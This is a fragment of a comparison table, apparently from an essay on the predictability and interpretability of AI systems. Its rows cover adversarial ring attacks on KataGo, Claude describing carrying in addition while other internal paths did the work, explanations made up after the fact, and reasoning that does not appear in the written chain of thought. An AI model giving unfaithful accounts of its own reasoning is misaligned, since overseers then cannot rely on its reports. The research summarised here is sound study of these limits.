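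| Rare, unhuman failures | A lot: KataGo's record gave no warning of the ring attack | A lot: new ring attacks won 65% and 56% of games after retraining | Little so far: Go players' decisions improved after such programs became available | Unknown: the Go studies did not test self-reports | Little from one failure: people also have illusions |
| An unfamiliar method | A lot outside the tested range: the pizza network with one hand failed on nearly opposite numbers | A lot: suppressing one path in Claude changed the last digit but kept the size of the total about right | Some: grandmasters improved without seeing AlphaZero's activations, but on few puzzles | A lot: Claude described carrying, but researchers traced two other paths | Little for competence: the clock network solved nearly all unseen sums. Disputed for a mind |
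| Reasoning outside the text | A lot: OpenAI found that chains of thought can reveal more than actions and answers alone | A lot: 7% to 13% of explanations were made up after the fact, so correcting the text may miss the cause | Little when the result includes its own argument: mathematicians simplified the unit-distance proof | A lot: Pachocki reports that models do increasingly well without writing | Little for competence: children used an arithmetic shortcut before they could report it |
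| Hardware | Little: the same program makes the same mistakes on a laptop and a server | Little: researchers changed Claude's answers by changing activations, not chips | A lot for copying every step: one token from a large model would take 4,400 years by hand | Little: training on human text is enough to explain Claude's wrong account | Little for competence, as Marr's cash register shows. Disputed for a mind |
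| A different route that is right on every input | None: ordinary addition predicts every answer | None: there are no wrong answers to correct | A lot: the clock network's formula takes 36 minutes by hand, and subtracting 113 takes seconds | A lot: Claude's correct sum came with a wrong explanation | Little for competence: every answer is right. Disputed for a mind |
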